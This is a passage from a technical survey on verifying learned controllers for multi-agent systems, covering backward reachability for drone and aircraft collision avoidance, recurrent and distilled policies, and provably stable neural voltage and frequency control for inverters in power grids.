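A backward analysis starts from the collision set, which is all the states that count as a collision. The backreachable set contains every state from which some permitted action leads to a collision in one step. The backprojection set contains only the states from which the policy's own action does so. A good avoidance policy therefore has a small backprojection set, even when the backreachable set is large.

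If the backprojection set lies inside the collision set, a system that starts outside the collision set never enters it. Any state outside the collision set is also outside the backprojection set, so the next state is outside the collision set too, and the same argument applies at every later step. This proves safety for all time from a one-step computation, so error does not accumulate. The argument still works if the tool overestimates the backprojection set, as long as the overestimate also fits inside the collision set.

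Backward analysis suits collision avoidance. A policy may steer past an obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. Many forward tools use convex sets, which have no holes or dents, so a set that covers both routes also covers the obstacle between them. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) shows this with one agent that follows a learned policy and another that never moves. No simulated path touched the stationary agent, but the forward sets overlapped it, so the forward proof failed. The backward proof succeeded because the backward set lay inside the collision set.

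Forward analysis is still more common because, according to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), existing backward methods scale poorly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis. Its backward part computes under-approximations, which contain only states from which the system reaches the target. If the target is a goal, the forward analysis can stop once its set of reachable states fits inside one of these under-approximations.

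### A second learned agent

Standard definitions of the verification problem are poorly suited to agents that react to one another. The definition in *Closing the Loop* (2026) has a single network, a set of disturbances, and an unsafe set for each time step. These unsafe sets can represent another aircraft on a known route, but not one that reacts, because its position at step five depends on what the first aircraft did at steps one to four.

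One solution is to merge all the agents into a single large system with one long state vector and one combined network. This is correct but slow. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, instead compute a separate box for each agent. An agent's next box depends only on its own current box and those of its neighbours, so each step splits into small optimization problems that can run in parallel. They timed both approaches on a line of vehicles in which each one follows the vehicle ahead:

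| Vehicles | Agent by agent | As one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 2 | 7.0 s | 75 s |
| 3 | 11.6 s | 563 s |
| 4 | 14.2 s | 3,637 s |
| 5 | 20.8 s | 41,025 s (11.4 hours) |

Gates and colleagues report identical bounds whether the agents are split or merged. This makes sense because a box cannot represent any relation between one agent's state and another's, so merging the agents preserves no extra information.

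The method computed reachable sets for nine vehicles over five steps of 0.1 seconds, starting with each vehicle's speed known to within 0.25%. It did the same for a power network with four generation areas over three steps of one second, after a sudden change of load in every area. Both systems have linear dynamics, and the neural networks have two hidden layers of 10 or 15 units. Simulated trajectories fall inside the reachable sets, but Gates and colleagues do not test the sets against a minimum gap between vehicles or a limit on the grid's frequency. Three seconds is also too short to show whether that frequency recovers.

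### ReBAR-MA: tracking relative position

Backward analysis has a different problem with two moving agents. They might collide anywhere on a fixed map, so tracing back from every possible collision covers the entire airspace. Dong and colleagues avoid this by tracking the position of one agent relative to the other, p = (position of agent 2) − (position of agent 1). The collision set is then a fixed small square around p = 0. They call the two-agent method ReBAR, for relative backward reachability, and the version for larger teams ReBAR-MA.

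The method assumes that time moves in steps, that each agent's motion follows a known linear equation, and that the networks use ReLU units. Every network receives the positions and velocities of all agents, with a bounded measurement error. For a pair of agents, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Choose a direction a, such as "to the right".
2. Among all joint states from which the two policies cause a collision at the next step, find the smallest value b of a·p. This is a mixed-integer linear program, with an on/off variable for each ReLU unit that could be in either state.
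3. Every dangerous relative position now satisfies a·p ≥ b, which rules out everything on one side of a line.
4. Repeat for other directions. The lines enclose a polygon that contains the whole backprojection set.
5. If the polygon fits inside the collision square, the pair is safe for all time. Otherwise, use the polygon as the new target to go back one more step, or keep it as a warning zone for use in flight.

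The polygon includes a relative position if a collision follows from it at some location in the arena and at some velocity the analysis allows. A relative position that is dangerous only in one corner of the arena therefore counts as dangerous everywhere, so some warnings will be false.

The main test has two agents in an arena 10 units wide. Each has a radius of 0.5 and can move at most one unit per step in each direction. Their paths to their goals can cross. Their networks imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written rule under which each agent chooses a velocity that avoids the other, assuming the other will do the same. Training used a million examples and reached a mean squared error of 0.001.

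Even so, the pair failed the proof. The polygon extended beyond the collision square, mainly where agent 2 is below and to the right of agent 1. Some of this danger is real, because simulations from a region where the agents start at least 1.5 units apart horizontally produced collisions at the next step. Dong and colleagues say the polygon also includes unsafe cases that two million random samples missed, but there is no way to tell such cases from false alarms using an over-approximation alone. It is also unclear how much the networks contributed to the failure, because the analysis allowed position readings to be wrong by up to 0.5, a whole radius, and the paper reports no test of the original rule under the same error.

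Computing the polygon took 11 seconds, or 10 seconds for a version in which the agents control their acceleration rather than their velocity. Dong and colleagues also computed backward sets for up to five steps, enough time for an agent to cross half the arena. In flight, checking whether the agents' uncertain positions overlap the polygon takes 1.4 milliseconds, because the check does not involve the networks. If there is no overlap, the next step is safe.

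These results assume that both agents follow the analysed policies. If one fails or an attacker takes it over, only the backreachable set still applies, since it allows for any action within the speed limits. In this example, two agents can close by two units per step in each direction, so one step back the set extends 3 units from p = 0, compared with 1 for the collision square. Five steps back, it extends 11 units and covers every relative position the arena allows. The analysis can therefore guarantee safety for a step or two after an agent stops following its policy, but not for five.

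### Ten agents, and eight real drones

For larger teams, ReBAR-MA runs the two-agent calculation for every pair. With networks that have two hidden layers of 20 units, the time per pair rose from 202 seconds in a team of two to 322 seconds in a team of ten. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so calculating them all would take about four hours one at a time, or a little over five minutes with enough processors to run them all at once. The check in flight took at most 1.6 milliseconds per pair.

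These ten agents were trained to imitate a rule for steering around a fixed obstacle, not to avoid one another, and the analysis correctly marked unsafe regions. The test therefore shows how computing time grows with team size, but does not establish that any team of ten is safe. Dong and colleagues report only one complete safety proof, for a case in which the second agent never moves.

The in-flight check also assumes that agents know where the others are. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested what this requires in practice by running forward reachability on board real drones outdoors, over 140 flights, six of them with a swarm of eight. Only 1% of the 330 papers on multi-robot systems they surveyed had tested more than three drones outdoors. Each drone computes a box of the positions it could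 occupy in the next four seconds and broadcasts it by radio. If a drone's box overlaps one it receives, it takes avoiding action.

A full check took about half a second, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500 milliseconds. The swarm avoided all collisions. The method needs no knowledge of the policy, so it would also work with learned policies. But the motion model only extends each drone's current movement, so a sharp turn can take a drone out of the box it has just announced. Drones also can't check boxes they don't receive. ReBAR-MA's check takes about a millisecond, so the radio link would probably be the slowest part there too, and a failure or an attack is likely to disrupt that link.

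### When it is enough to check each agent separately

ReBAR-MA splits the problem into pairs. The definition that Marzari and colleagues propose for cooperative teams goes further and splits it into single agents. It also allows for memory. Let fᵢ be the policy of agent i, oᵢ its current observation, and Hᵢ* the set of memory states that a real history could have left it in. Then the team violates the requirement if and only if

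there is an agent i and a memory state h in Hᵢ* such that fᵢ(h, oᵢ) lies in Y,

where Y is again the set of unsafe outputs. The cost of checking grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

Checking each agent separately is enough for a rule that each agent follows or breaks on its own, such as a minimum green time for traffic signals. The team's requirement must be a conjunction of individual ones, Φ₁ and Φ₂ and … and Φₙ, where Φᵢ depends only on what agent i observes, remembers and does. "No two drones collide" does not have this form, because it relates the positions of two drones.

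Suppose two drones meet head-on, and the individual rule is never to fly straight on when another drone is directly ahead. One swerves to its left and the other to its right. Both obey the rule, but because they face each other they swerve to the same side and may still collide. The check can also condemn a safe pair, for instance if one drone holds its course while the other gets out of the way. So for collisions, a pass doesn't prove that the team is safe and a failure doesn't prove that it is unsafe. (Inverters on a shared power line raise the same problem, because controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable together.)

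A stricter rule for each drone can make it possible to prove that the drones won't collide using individual checks and one additional proof. For example, if both drones must always swerve right, individual checks can establish that each one obeys the rule. The additional proof, which needs a plant model, must show that any two drones obeying it miss each other.

Collisions can be checked one pair at a time, because a team is free of collisions exactly when every pair is. Each check must still cover every possible position of the other agents, because the pair's two networks also take those positions as inputs. The formulation by Dong and colleagues does this by letting the state of the whole team vary. Checking pairs is not enough for a requirement such as "at least one drone stays in radio range of the base", which depends on the whole team.

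### Policies with memory

Agents that observe only part of their environment often use recurrent networks, which update a list of numbers called the hidden state at each step and use it as an input to the next. Over-approximation can then build up in the hidden state as well as in the physical state.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a small example. A network has two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a memory z that starts at 0 and changes by

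z′ = max(0, z + max(0, x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂)).

The amount added never exceeds the amount subtracted, so z always stays at 0. Interval bounds put the added term between 0 and 1 and the subtracted term between 0 and 2, so they allow z to rise by 1 at each step. These bounds are enough to prove that z is at most 2 after two steps, but after three steps the upper bound is 3, which leaves it undecided whether z is still at most 2. An exact method that writes all the steps as one mixed-integer program can prove that it is. Hosseini and colleagues compute the faster bounds first and use them to fix as many ReLU units as possible before calling the exact solver. On a single-agent lunar landing task, this cut the time for ten steps from 1,392–2,241 seconds to 396–553 seconds.

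Their specifications use linear temporal logic, which can express that something always holds, eventually holds, or holds until something else does. The proofs cover every behaviour the model of the environment permits, including disturbances. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can settle every property with an unlimited time horizon, but two partial methods settle some of them. To prove that a condition always holds, the tool looks for an invariant, a set of acceptable states that includes every starting state and that the system cannot leave. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, it looks for a path that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring, because the system could repeat that loop for ever. Using an invariant, they proved in under 12 seconds that one recurrent policy keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. The proof applies only to a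 piecewise-linear approximation of the physics, which their solver requires.

The multi-agent results are much more modest. Teams of two and four agents must spread out over a set of landmarks. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays for t steps, and whether it keeps returning to one. They tested t up to 9, and the time needed grew almost exponentially with t. They report that the first property holds and the second fails. This is impossible with the formulas as written, because any agent that satisfies the first property also satisfies the second, so two labels are probably swapped.

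Neither property covers collisions, but the first has almost the same form as the definition of resilience in signal temporal logic, which requires service to return within a set time and then last for another set time. In principle, the same check could test whether a team recovers from a failure, if the team started from the states the failure leaves behind. With t limited to 9, the check would cover only very fast recoveries.

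Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace proof with an estimate. Most combinations of numbers in a hidden state could never arise from a real history, and including them distorts the result. They therefore record the hidden states that occur as the policy trains and use them to train a classifier to identify which are feasible in a given situation. Their method, RNN-ProVe, samples hidden states at random, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts how many of the rest lead the policy to an unwanted action. For one agent on a 4-by-4 grid, an exact calculation put the share of violations at 1.44%. Sampling without the classifier gave 23.87%, and RNN-ProVe gave 1.42%, in 0.03 seconds instead of 223.

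The confidence in these figures comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An estimate from N independent samples is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The classifier's own error adds to ε. In the multi-agent test, two agents must push a box together, and the unwanted behaviour is failing to push when in position. The estimated share of this behaviour was 1.18% on a 10-by-10 grid and 1.73% on a 20-by-20 grid, with margins of 1.76 and 2.12 percentage points at 99% confidence. Each margin is larger than its estimate, so both results are compatible with no violations.

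These numbers are again defined for each agent separately, and the team's score is that of its worst agent. If each of two agents fails in 1.18% of cases, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 2.36%. The percentages also count every feasible hidden state equally, however often it occurs in operation. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.01 percentage points at 99% confidence would take about 265 million accepted samples, even with a perfect classifier. Because "feasible" here means similar to what happened in training, the estimate doesn't cover the unfamiliar histories that a failed sensor or an attack would produce.

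### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to translate the policy into something easier to check. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for simulated drones that search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. The drones learned how to move and which of 128 possible messages to send to others within range. For each drone, Farooq and Iqbal used 100,000 examples to train a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions about things such as distances and messages, to predict the network's action. A tree has about 1,800 questions and chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of new cases.

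They then converted the trees into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each next state, for PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of events in such models. A joint model of five drones would be too large, so they modelled each pair and added up the collision probabilities of the ten pairs. If the figure for each pair is right, the sum is at least the probability that any collision occurs. For five drones it came to 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Verification took 52 minutes and showed that 16 of 18 properties held, including all five safety properties. The drones did not meet the target of finding everything within 200 steps at least half the time, or a target for dividing up the work.

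The figures for the pairs are estimates, because each pair's model represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal say that their bounds are not provably conservative. For seven drones, they put the worst-case effect of errors in these statistics at 1.68 percentage points over 21 pairs. Adding this to their figure of 0.41% gives about 2.1%, which is above the 1% limit, although they write that the total stays well below it. Adding up the risks for each pair also becomes less useful as teams grow. With ten drones and a risk of 0.03% per pair, the total is 1.35%, above the limit even though each pair is safe.

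Even a perfect proof about the trees would not automatically apply to the networks. Farooq and Iqbal derive a bound for the transfer,

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε,

where p is the probability of a collision, H the number of steps and ε the rate at which tree and network disagree. It assumes the worst, that any single disagreement could cause a collision. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound says nothing, as they acknowledge. To keep the total under 1%, tree and network would have to agree in about 99.9965% of cases.

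The proof does not transfer to the original networks, so the evidence about them comes from simulation. Over 10,000 episodes, the networks collided in 0.2% and found all the targets in 48.2%, compared with 0.3% and 43.8% in the tree model. The safety figures may match better because few of the disagreements between the trees and the networks happen close to a collision. The simulation alone is good evidence that the networks collide in under 1% of episodes under the simulated conditions, where drones start at random positions. Neither the simulation nor the tree model covers clustered or hostile starting positions.

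An operator could fly the trees instead of the networks, so the analysis of the trees would not have to carry over to the networks. The analysis would then describe the policy in use, though it would still rely on approximate models of the other drones and a simplified grid. The drones might find all the targets slightly less often than they would with the networks. Farooq and Iqbal also found that the design of the messages affects how closely trees match the networks. Networks that exchange continuous signals did the task about as well as those that use messages from a fixed list, but trees matched the continuous-signal networks only about 85% of the time.

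## Voltage control by inverters: stability built into the policy

For aircraft and drones, researchers mostly verify a policy after training it, and it may fail. For voltage control, they know a property of policies that makes voltages settle in a standard grid model, and they can design neural networks that keep this property whatever weights training produces.

### Why inverters can make voltages oscillate

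An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current of the grid. On a sunny day in a street with many panels, power flows back towards the substation and raises the voltage along the line. In the evening, demand lowers it again. Voltages should normally stay within 5% of their rated value. Older equipment, such as tap-changing transformers, moves mechanically and is too slow to respond to the change in solar output when a cloud passes.

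Inverters are much faster. They can inject or absorb reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth each cycle without delivering net energy. Injecting it raises the nearby voltage, and absorbing it lowers that voltage. Under a Volt-Var rule, each inverter sets its reactive power according to the voltage it measures. The grid-connection standard IEEE 1547 provides for such rules, made of straight-line segments. *Power Flow Solvability with Volt-Var Controlled Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) lists control instability and voltage oscillations among the problems these rules can cause.

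The oscillations arise because the inverters on a line affect one another's voltage. When the voltage is too high, each inverter absorbs roughly enough reactive power to correct the error by itself. Together they push the voltage too low, so they all inject reactive power and push it too high again.

The usual model of this effect is linear:

v = Xq + v₀

Here v lists the voltages at the inverters, q lists their reactive power (positive when they inject), and v₀ lists the voltages they would have without it. The entry of X for two inverters is the reactance, a measure of electrical length, of the stretch of line they share on the way to the substation. Two inverters far out on the same line therefore affect each other strongly. At each step the inverters measure the voltages and adjust:

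q(t+1) = q(t) + e(f(v(t)) − q(t))

The joint policy f gives each inverter a target, and the step size e, between 0 and 1, sets how far the inverter moves towards that target before it measures again.

### Two inverters on one line

Suppose the line has two sections, each with a reactance of 0.3, and an inverter at the end of each. Then

X = [[0.3, 0.3], [0.3, 0.6]].

Each inverter's policy has a slope of −1.5, so a 0.01 rise in voltage lowers its target by 0.015. With e = 1, both inverters reach their targets in one step. For simplicity, their output has no limits.

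If only the inner inverter acts, a deviation d from the settled voltage becomes −1.5 × 0.3 × d = −0.45d one step later, so it changes sign but shrinks by more than half. If only the outer inverter acts, the factor is −1.5 × 0.6 = −0.9, so the voltage still settles, though slowly.

Each inverter would pass a test on its own, but when both act, each step multiplies the deviations by the matrix −1.5X. The larger eigenvalue of X is about 0.785, so a deviation with the matching pattern, about 1.6 times as large at the outer inverter as at the inner one, is multiplied by about −1.18. It changes sign and grows by 18% at every step, reaching about five times its original size after ten steps. Real inverters would reach their output limits, and the voltages would probably keep swinging between two extremes.

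With a smaller step size of e = 0.8, the worst factor is 1 − 0.8 × (1 + 1.18) = −0.74, and the voltages settle.

### The monotonicity theorem

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, proved how small the steps must be for a whole class of non-linear policies. The joint policy has to be monotonically decreasing, which for several inverters means that

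(f(v) − f(v′)) · (v − v′) ≤ 0

for any two sets of voltages v and v′. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Let L be the steepest slope of f, so that a change in v never produces a change in f more than L times as large, and let ‖X‖ be the largest eigenvalue of X. If f is monotonically decreasing and

e < min(1, 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²)),

the model has exactly one equilibrium, and the voltages converge to it from any starting point.

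At least one equilibrium exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the inverters' output is bounded and f is continuous. Suppose there were two, and let Δv and Δq be the differences between their voltages and between their reactive powers. Monotonicity makes Δq · Δv zero or negative. But the grid model gives Δv = XΔq, so Δq · Δv = Δq · XΔq, which is positive because all the eigenvalues of X are positive. This contradiction means there is only one equilibrium.

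Convergence follows from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step. Let d be the deviation of the voltages from equilibrium and r the matching deviation of the targets, f(v) − f(v*), where v* is the equilibrium. One update turns d into (1 − e)d + eXr. The Lyapunov function is D = d · X⁻¹d, a squared distance that weights the deviations by the inverse of X. Its value after the update is

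D′ = (1 − e)²D + 2e(1 − e) r · d + e² r · Xr.

Monotonicity makes the middle term zero or negative, so the proof can drop it. The weighting by X⁻¹ exists for this purpose. With an ordinary squared distance, the middle term would contain d · Xr, whose sign monotonicity doesn't determine. The last term is at most e²L²‖X‖²D, because r is at most L times as long as d and the squared length of d is at most ‖X‖D. Therefore

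D′ ≤ [(1 − e)² + e²L²‖X‖²] D,

and the bracket is below 1 exactly when e < 2/(1 + L²‖X‖²).

In the two-inverter example, L‖X‖ is about 1.18, so the theorem guarantees stability for e below about 0.84. This is only slightly too strict, since the true limit is 0.92. The earlier *Learning Provably Stable Local Volt/Var Controllers for Efficient Network Operation* (Yuan, Cavraro and colleagues, 2022) gave a much stricter limit of 2/(1 + L‖X‖)², which would be 0.42 in the example. On the IEEE 37-bus feeder, a standard test feeder (a bus is a connection point), with five solar generators, the 2022 limit was 0.369. The newer theorem gives about 0.72 for the same values of L and ‖X‖. In simulations of that feeder with constant load, the inverters settled with e = 0.1 but not with e = 1.

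### Networks that satisfy the condition by construction

The 2022 design by Yuan and colleagues gives each inverter a network whose only input is that inverter's voltage, v. The network's output is a sum of terms w · max(0, v − b), each of which adds a bend at voltage b. Between the Jth bend and the next, the slope is the sum of the first J weights, so the output never rises with voltage if each of these sums is zero or negative. Training can enforce this condition directly. A last step clips the output to the inverter's range, and clipping cannot make the output rise with voltage.

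If each inverter's policy lowers its output as its own voltage rises, every term in the monotonicity sum is zero or negative. The 2025 theorem requires only that the total be zero or negative, so inverters that exchange measurements can use policies that would fail the condition individually.

Yuan and colleagues build such policies from input convex neural networks. The structure of these networks, typically a ban on negative weights between hidden layers, ensures that the output g is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the inputs. The joint policy is the downhill slope of that function, f(v) = −∇g(v). As you move in a straight line across a convex function, the slope along that line never decreases, so f meets the condition with any weights that training produces. The network also needs smooth activation functions, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps at each bend, which would make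 L infinite. Inverters that can all communicate with one another form a group with its own convex network, and an inverter in several groups adds up the slopes from their networks.

For example, let two inverters share g = ½(v₁ + v₂)², which gives each the target −(v₁ + v₂). If the first voltage rises by 1 unit and the second falls by 2, both targets rise by 1. The first inverter injects more even though its own voltage has risen, because its neighbour's voltage has fallen further. No decreasing local policy could do this, but the condition still holds because the sum is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.

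Output limits can break the stability guarantee. If the second inverter is already injecting as much as it can, its target cannot rise, and the sum becomes 1 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = 1. The voltages may still settle, but the theorem no longer proves that they will. Yuan and colleagues clip the outputs in their experiments and acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis omits clipping. This gap matters in practice because inverters reach their limits when voltages are worst. The 2022 design does not have this gap.

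### Reinforcement learning without and with the constraint

Both designs use supervised learning. A solver computes the best reactive power for many recorded combinations of load and sunshine, and the networks learn to reproduce its solutions from voltages alone. The evidence about reinforcement learning comes from other groups.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares seven algorithms on simulated networks with 6, 22 and 38 inverters. Each inverter is an agent that observes its own region of the network, and the shared reward penalizes voltage deviations and the use of reactive power. Nothing constrains the policies to be stable. Two algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3, generally did well, while two others that had performed well in games did poorly. The best shape for the voltage penalty was different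 on each network.

Wang and colleagues then compared MADDPG with an optimizer that knows the whole network and with droop control, a hand-set Volt-Var rule. On the smallest network, all three kept the voltage of a difficult bus within limits, and the learned policies wasted less power than droop control. On the largest network, on a winter day, the learned policies moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both losses and voltage deviation. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was using one policy for all seasons. They conclude that the learned policies did not significantly outperform droop control and were sometimes worse.

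Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, tested the effect of a stability constraint directly. Their policy u outputs a change in reactive power instead of a target, so the deviation from the rated voltage evolves as d(t+1) = d(t) − Xu(d(t)). They proved that the voltages return to their rated values after small deviations if each inverter's policy is zero at the rated voltage, increases with the voltage, and has a slope below a bound kᵢ. Together, the bounds must satisfy diag(k) ≺ 2X⁻¹, meaning that 2X⁻¹ − diag(k) has only positive eigenvalues. A policy that meets these conditions always moves reactive power in the direction that reduces the local deviation, which would rule out the error in Wang's winter test.

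Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network for each inverter on a simulated 33-bus feeder, from that inverter's own readings and its part of the cost. Without the slope bounds, the trained controllers produced large, growing oscillations even though their cost in training was low. With the bounds, the voltages settled, and the average cost was 0.36, compared with 0.44 for the best linear controllers. Using a single bound for all inverters instead of separate ones raised the average cost slightly, to 0.38.

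The method is only partly model-free. The agents learn without knowing X, but somebody has to know X to compute the bounds.

### Tests on a campus microgrid

Yuan and colleagues tested their 2025 design in a simulation of the University of California, San Diego microgrid, which has 49 buses and 13 solar generators with controllers. They trained the networks on 22 days of campus data from February 2020 and tested them on the last day of the month, with a step size of 0.1. The objective to be minimized combines voltage deviations with power losses.

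| Controller | Cost over the day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.376 | – |
| Learned, no communication | 0.772 | 67.5% |
| Learned, five groups | 0.758 | 68.1% |
| Learned, two overlapping groups | 0.721 | 69.6% |
| Learned, all 13 connected | 0.699 | 70.6% |
| Optimizer with full information | 0.456 | 80.8% |

The inverters achieve most of the benefit without communication. Connecting all 13 closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the optimizer. Part of what is left is due to the stability guarantee, which requires an inverter's action to fall as the voltages rise, even though the best action doesn't always do so. Measurement noise of 1% raised the costs by less than half a percent.

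The experiment shows how well the controllers perform, but it is weak evidence of stability. It includes no unconstrained network for comparison, and Yuan and colleagues refer to their earlier papers for examples of instability. They also do not report the slope L of the trained policies, so a reader cannot check whether a step size of 0.1 satisfies the theorem's condition.

### Gains that keep changing in operation

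Ding and Pournaras want agents in critical infrastructure to keep learning after deployment, but a proof about fixed weights normally stops applying once the weights change. Dong and Cui (2026), in *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, found a way to keep the proof valid during learning for a very simple kind of policy. Each inverter has one adjustable number, its gain kᵢ, and changes its reactive power by −kᵢ times its voltage deviation. It improves the gain by gradient descent on a cost function that covers the voltages of the whole network.

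Calculating that gradient would normally require data from every bus. But X is symmetric, so one inverter affects another's voltage exactly as much as the other affects its own. Dong and Cui proved that, as a result, each inverter can compute its part of the gradient exactly from its own voltage readings. When the cost looks only one step ahead, the formula is

−2 dᵢ(0) dᵢ(1) + λkᵢ,

where dᵢ(0) and dᵢ(1) are two successive deviations at inverter i and λ sets a penalty on large gains. If both deviations have the same sign, the correction was too weak, and the first term pushes the gain up. If the sign has flipped, the inverter overshot, and both terms push the gain down. For a horizon of T steps, the inverter needs 2T readings. The result is exact only if the load stays constant while it collects them.

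This is closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised learning, because the inverters improve from the results of their own actions. But it uses no neural network or random exploration.

The stability proof covers the learning process itself. In general, switching between gains can make a system unstable even when each gain is stable on its own. Here, every inverter keeps its gain in a fixed range, and every combination of gains in those ranges satisfies the matrix condition used by Cui and colleagues. The same Lyapunov function decreases under every combination, so updating the gains cannot cause instability. If load changes move the voltages by at most r per step, the deviation eventually stays below √(λmax/λmin) · r/(1 − ρ), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of X and ρ < 1 is the slowest rate at which deviations shrink. Choosing the ranges requires some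 knowledge of X, but updating the gains does not.

Dong and Cui simulated a 33-bus feeder using the non-linear power-flow equations and 30 days of recorded load and solar profiles. With fixed gains, voltages were outside the 5% limits for an average of 20.8 minutes a day. With learning, the average fell to 0.9 minutes and the mean daily cost fell by 41%. On the day they describe in detail, load rose sharply after 3 p.m. and the inverters responded by raising their gains. The only comparison is with fixed gains that did not suit those conditions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement better fixed gains would have achieved.

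### Learned frequency control

Frequency reflects the balance between generation and load across a whole grid. When load suddenly exceeds generation, the generators slow and the frequency falls until their governors increase their output. It falls faster in a microgrid (a small grid that can run on its own) because it has few heavy rotating machines. A wind turbine can help for a few seconds by giving up some of the energy stored in its spinning blades.

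*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation learning to train a neural network to control this response. An optimizer is given the size of each disturbance and computes the smallest intervention that keeps the frequency within its limit. The network learns to reproduce that intervention from four measurements: the diesel generator's speed, mechanical power and valve position, and the turbine's rotor speed.

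In a preliminary experiment, a linear controller trained only to imitate the optimizer, without a stability constraint, kept the first dip in frequency within the limit, but the frequency then diverged. Kamal and colleagues therefore require a Lyapunov function V = x · Px, where x lists the four measurements as deviations from normal and training chooses the matrix P along with the weights. The proof uses only the fact that each activation function's output stays within a known range set by its input (for tanh, between zero and the input itself). This turns the stability condition into a matrix inequality, and training alternates between matching the optimizer and satisfying the inequality.

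They then ran a detailed simulation of a microgrid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. When load rose by 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.5 Hz, the safety limit, with the learned controller and to about 59.35 Hz without it. The controller leaves almost no margin because the optimizer the network imitates uses as little of the turbine's energy as the limit allows. In the simplified model, small imitation errors pushed some runs slightly below the limit.

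The proof behind the guarantee in the title establishes stability but not the frequency limit, and only for a simplified linear model with one network. It also leaves out the load change, so it shows that the model returns to rest from a disturbed state but not what happens while the extra load remains. Kamal and colleagues also simulated two networks on separate generator-turbine pairs without communication, and both generators stayed within the frequency limit. No proof covers that case, and the two-inverter example shows why one would be useful.

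*Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) extends the monotone design to frequency control, specifically the slower task of returning the frequency to its nominal value. Its networks are strictly monotone by construction. Training simulates the closed loop step by step and adjusts the weights to reduce a cost that includes the largest frequency deviation.

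### How far the voltage guarantee reaches

The monotonicity theorem comes closer than most results for learned controllers to guaranteeing recovery. In the two-inverter example with e = 0.5, D falls by at least 40% per step, so it is down by 99% within nine steps, however far from equilibrium the voltages started. But an operator also needs the voltages to settle within the 5% limits, and the theorem does not guarantee that. Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out that purely local control can settle at an unacceptable voltage even when the inverters have enough capacity to prevent it.

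The guarantee holds for any starting point only in the linear model. For the real grid, which is non-linear, the same proof shows that voltages return to equilibrium if they start close enough to it. Yuan and colleagues leave the size of that region to future work, and a severe fault could push the grid outside it. The non-linear equations may also have no solution for some values of q, whereas the linear equation always has one. *Power Flow Solvability with Volt-Var Controlled Inverter-Based Resources* addresses this problem. The successful tests with non-linear simulators suggest that the linear model is good enough in ordinary conditions, but they don't include faults.

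The theorem also assumes that load and sunshine stay constant while the voltages settle. Yuan and colleagues prove a weaker result for changing conditions, where the remaining deviation grows with the size of the disturbances. The model leaves out the inverters' internal dynamics, which matter more the faster the inverters update.

Operators often reconfigure distribution lines, for example to restore supply after a fault. This changes X but not the policies, which remain decreasing, so only the limit on the step size changes. If both sections of the example line became twice as long electrically, the limit would fall from 0.84 to 0.31. With e = 0.8, which was safe before, deviations would now grow by almost 70% per step. A step size of e = 0.3 would be safe in both cases. The guarantee can therefore still hold after a change of topology, provided that somebody has calculated ‖X‖ for every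 configuration the grid might use. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of learning methods that take the grid's wiring as an input, still lists changing topology and formal guarantees of feasibility as open challenges for voltage control.

The loss of an inverter is easier to handle if the policies are local. If one fails and its output stays constant, the others still have decreasing policies, and removing a row and column from X cannot increase ‖X‖. The proof still applies to the inverters that remain, although they may not have enough capacity to bring the voltages within limits. (A hijacked inverter is a different matter, since it need not follow a decreasing policy.)

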